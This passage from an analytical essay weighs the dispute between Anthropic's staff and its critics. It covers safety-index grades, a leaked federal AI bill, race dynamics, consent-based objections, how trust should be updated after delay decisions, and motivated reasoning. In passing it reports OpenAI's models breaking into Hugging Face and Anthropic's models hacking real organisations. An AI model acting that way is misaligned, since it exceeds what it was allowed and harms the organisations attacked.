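| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

Anthropic ranked first overall and was 0.04 points short of a B-. It also got a D+ for existential safety, where the experts judged the whole industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". Anthropic's staff can cite the overall result, while its critics can cite the existential safety grade.

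The overall grade depends heavily on how much each area counts. Anthropic's six letter grades, converted into numbers, average about 2.55 if they count equally. If existential safety made up half the total, the average would fall to 2.05, a C. Anthropic would still lead, because OpenAI would fall to 1.78, a C-. The weighting therefore affects the ranking less than it affects the grades, at least among the top three companies.

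Neither the ranking nor the grades measure how likely a catastrophe is. A company can earn a good mark for sharing information about a model it doesn't know how to control. The evidence also stops a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and before Anthropic discovered that its own models had hacked real organisations.

The choice of experts is another difficulty. David Krueger later signed the MisAnthropic Statement, and Sneha Revanur founded and leads Encode, where Calvin works. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't check whether these two graded Anthropic more harshly than the other experts did. The panel still ranked Anthropic first, which suggests some of the company's critics would agree it is better than its rivals.

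The argument over the leaked bill was also partly about baselines. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a dangerous model with inadequate safeguards, relying on an independent evaluator's assessment. Hashim found this much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He also thought the draft arguably made a dangerous release harder to stop than under current law.

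Cimino replied that export controls and other national security powers would remain. The government had already used an export-control order to suspend Fable 5 within days of its launch in June. The reply is a fair answer about federal powers, but not about the state laws the bill would override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, used a third baseline, what the danger requires. Because some mistakes with frontier AI might be permanent, he wanted the government to be able to stop a model first and argue about it in court later.

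Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has promised changes, and Cimino wrote that the new text would make the states' role clearer. A revised draft could settle whether the company had simply worded the first one badly, but not how strong a law ought to be.

The right baseline depends on the decision, so no experiment can show which one is correct. A customer choosing between Claude and ChatGPT needs a ranking, and so does a researcher who has already decided to work at a frontier company. A legislator deciding whether anyone should be allowed to build superintelligence needs an absolute standard. Insiders go wrong when they give the legislator a ranking, and critics go wrong if they tell the customer that Anthropic is unsafe without mentioning that the alternatives may be worse.

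### What Anthropic does to the race

Anthropic's purchases of chips and computing power help keep a good influence in the lead if its presence makes rivals more careful, but they add to the danger if its presence makes rivals hurry.

Rivals adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic did, but *Two Anthropics*, an outtake from a longer profile of Amodei, points out that pressure from regulators could also explain this. A clearer test would be whether rivals copied a costly safeguard that no regulator had asked for. Amodei's reply contains an example that counts against him. He wrote that Anthropic's biological filters are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes use this to win customers. In that case, at least some rivals used the higher standard to compete with Anthropic instead of copying it.

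The delay of Mythos supports Amodei better. He said it gave organisations time to strengthen their systems before models with similar hacking abilities became common. By October, Anthropic considered a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so the delay gave defenders only a short head start. Anthropic's partners could show how much it helped by publishing how many serious flaws they fixed before June and how many of those flaws attackers later tried to exploit.

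This evidence would narrow the disagreement without ending it. It could show that Anthropic had prevented particular attacks, but both sides worry most about a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

### Acts that may be wrong whatever their effects

Some critics wouldn't change their minds even if Anthropic could prove that it had made the AI race safer. They believe that nobody may risk other people's lives without their permission, or that a company may not mislead legislators even to keep influence it would use for good. The signatories include several moral philosophers, including Jeff McMahan, Peter Railton and Christopher Kutz, whose theory of complicity fits this view.

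If Calvin's eighth item, "you can't do safety from second place," is true, an insider who judges actions by their results has a strong reason to race. A critic who thinks the race itself wrongs the public can accept the claim and still object, because it doesn't give anyone the right to pursue safety from first place.

Staff and critics often talk past each other because neither side says how far its principle goes. It would help to ask both whether Anthropic would be right to take part if its participation cut the chance of extinction from 12 per cent to 10, and whether it would be right if the cut were from 12 per cent to 1. A critic who answers no both times has an objection that doesn't depend on evidence about the race. An insider who would accept any reduction, however small, is treating consent as irrelevant. Most people would probably fall somewhere in between, and could then argue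 about how large a reduction would justify taking part.

Soares, writing as So8res, partly avoids the problem by judging Anthropic's leaders by their own beliefs. He argues that the company doesn't behave sensibly even if its leaders are right about the danger. Evidence can help settle that kind of criticism, because testing it only requires comparing what the leaders say with what they do.

### Trust in what the company will do next

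Much of the dispute is about decisions that Anthropic hasn't made yet. People who trust Anthropic expect it to use the flexibility in its new scaling policy to respond sensibly to new evidence, while people who don't trust it expect it to use that flexibility to avoid stopping.

An insider and a critic can see the same good deed and still disagree widely about whether a company is trustworthy. Suppose a trustworthy company would delay a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time, and an untrustworthy one would do so 40 per cent of the time to protect its reputation. Each delay then doubles the odds that the company is trustworthy. An insider who began at 50 per cent would reach 67 per cent after one delay and 80 per cent after two. A critic who began at 10 per cent would reach 18 per cent and then 31 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly, but the critic still thinks the company probably can't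 be trusted.

More decisions would eventually bring the views of insiders and critics closer together, but they may not have time to wait for many. They could learn faster from decisions they predict differently. Before the next big model, each side could write down how likely Anthropic is to delay it by three months if METR's team finds a serious risk of sabotage. Suppose insiders said 90 per cent and critics said 30. If METR found the risk and Anthropic released the model without the delay, that result would be seven times as likely on the critics' view as on the insiders' (70 per cent against 10). A delay would be three times as likely on the insiders' view as on the critics'.

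This works only if both sides agree in advance on what counts as a serious risk and what counts as a delay. Amodei's list and Calvin's list are much weaker evidence, because each man chose his examples after the event.

### Self-selection, loyalty and the rewards of criticism

Critics and insiders often explain each other's views by psychology. The simplest of these explanations is self-selection. Suppose that out of 1,000 qualified researchers, 300 think Anthropic makes AI safer and 700 don't. If the company hires only from the 300, nearly all its staff will approve of it, although most qualified people disagree. Signatures have the same weakness, since readers can't tell from the MisAnthropic Statement's 1,000 names how many people read it and declined to sign.

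People who have chosen a side tend to read the evidence in its favour, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. In 1995 Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of volunteers the same file on a lawsuit over a road accident. One volunteer in each pair bargained for the injured motorcyclist and the other for the driver. Among pairs who learned their sides before reading the file, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of those who learned them afterwards. Unlike Anthropic's staff, the volunteers had no colleagues to disappoint or years of work to justify.

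Critics have their own reasons to judge a company harshly. A harsh post spreads further than a balanced one, and a campaigner who admits that Anthropic did something well may annoy allies and donors. Some critics once admired the company or had friends there, and people can judge a friend who disappoints them more severely than a stranger who behaves worse.

Discussion alone may not bring the two sides together. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to study each other's arguments for several weeks. At the end, the typical worried participant still put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the typical sceptic put it at 0.12 per cent. The study was small and concerned AI in general, not the conduct of a company, but it suggests that people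 can understand each other's reasons well and still hardly change their views.

None of this shows who is right about Anthropic. Both volunteers in each pair in Babcock's experiment were likely to be biased, but one of them could still have been close to what a judge would award. Self-selection could fill a company with people who are wrong about it, or with the people who understood it best. Why somebody holds a belief matters most when others have to take that person's word, and very little when they can check the argument.

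Some of the bias should be measurable. According to 凤凰网, Calvin claimed that if OpenAI had done the same nine things, Anthropic's employees would have condemned it for greed. Researchers could test this by describing less familiar decisions to staff and critics, attributing each one at random to Anthropic or OpenAI, and asking how serious it was. If Anthropic's staff were more lenient when they saw their own company's name, that would support Calvin's claim. The critics should take the same test with Amodei's list. Some difference would be reasonable on either side, because a company's record is a legitimate reason to give it more or less benefit of the doubt.
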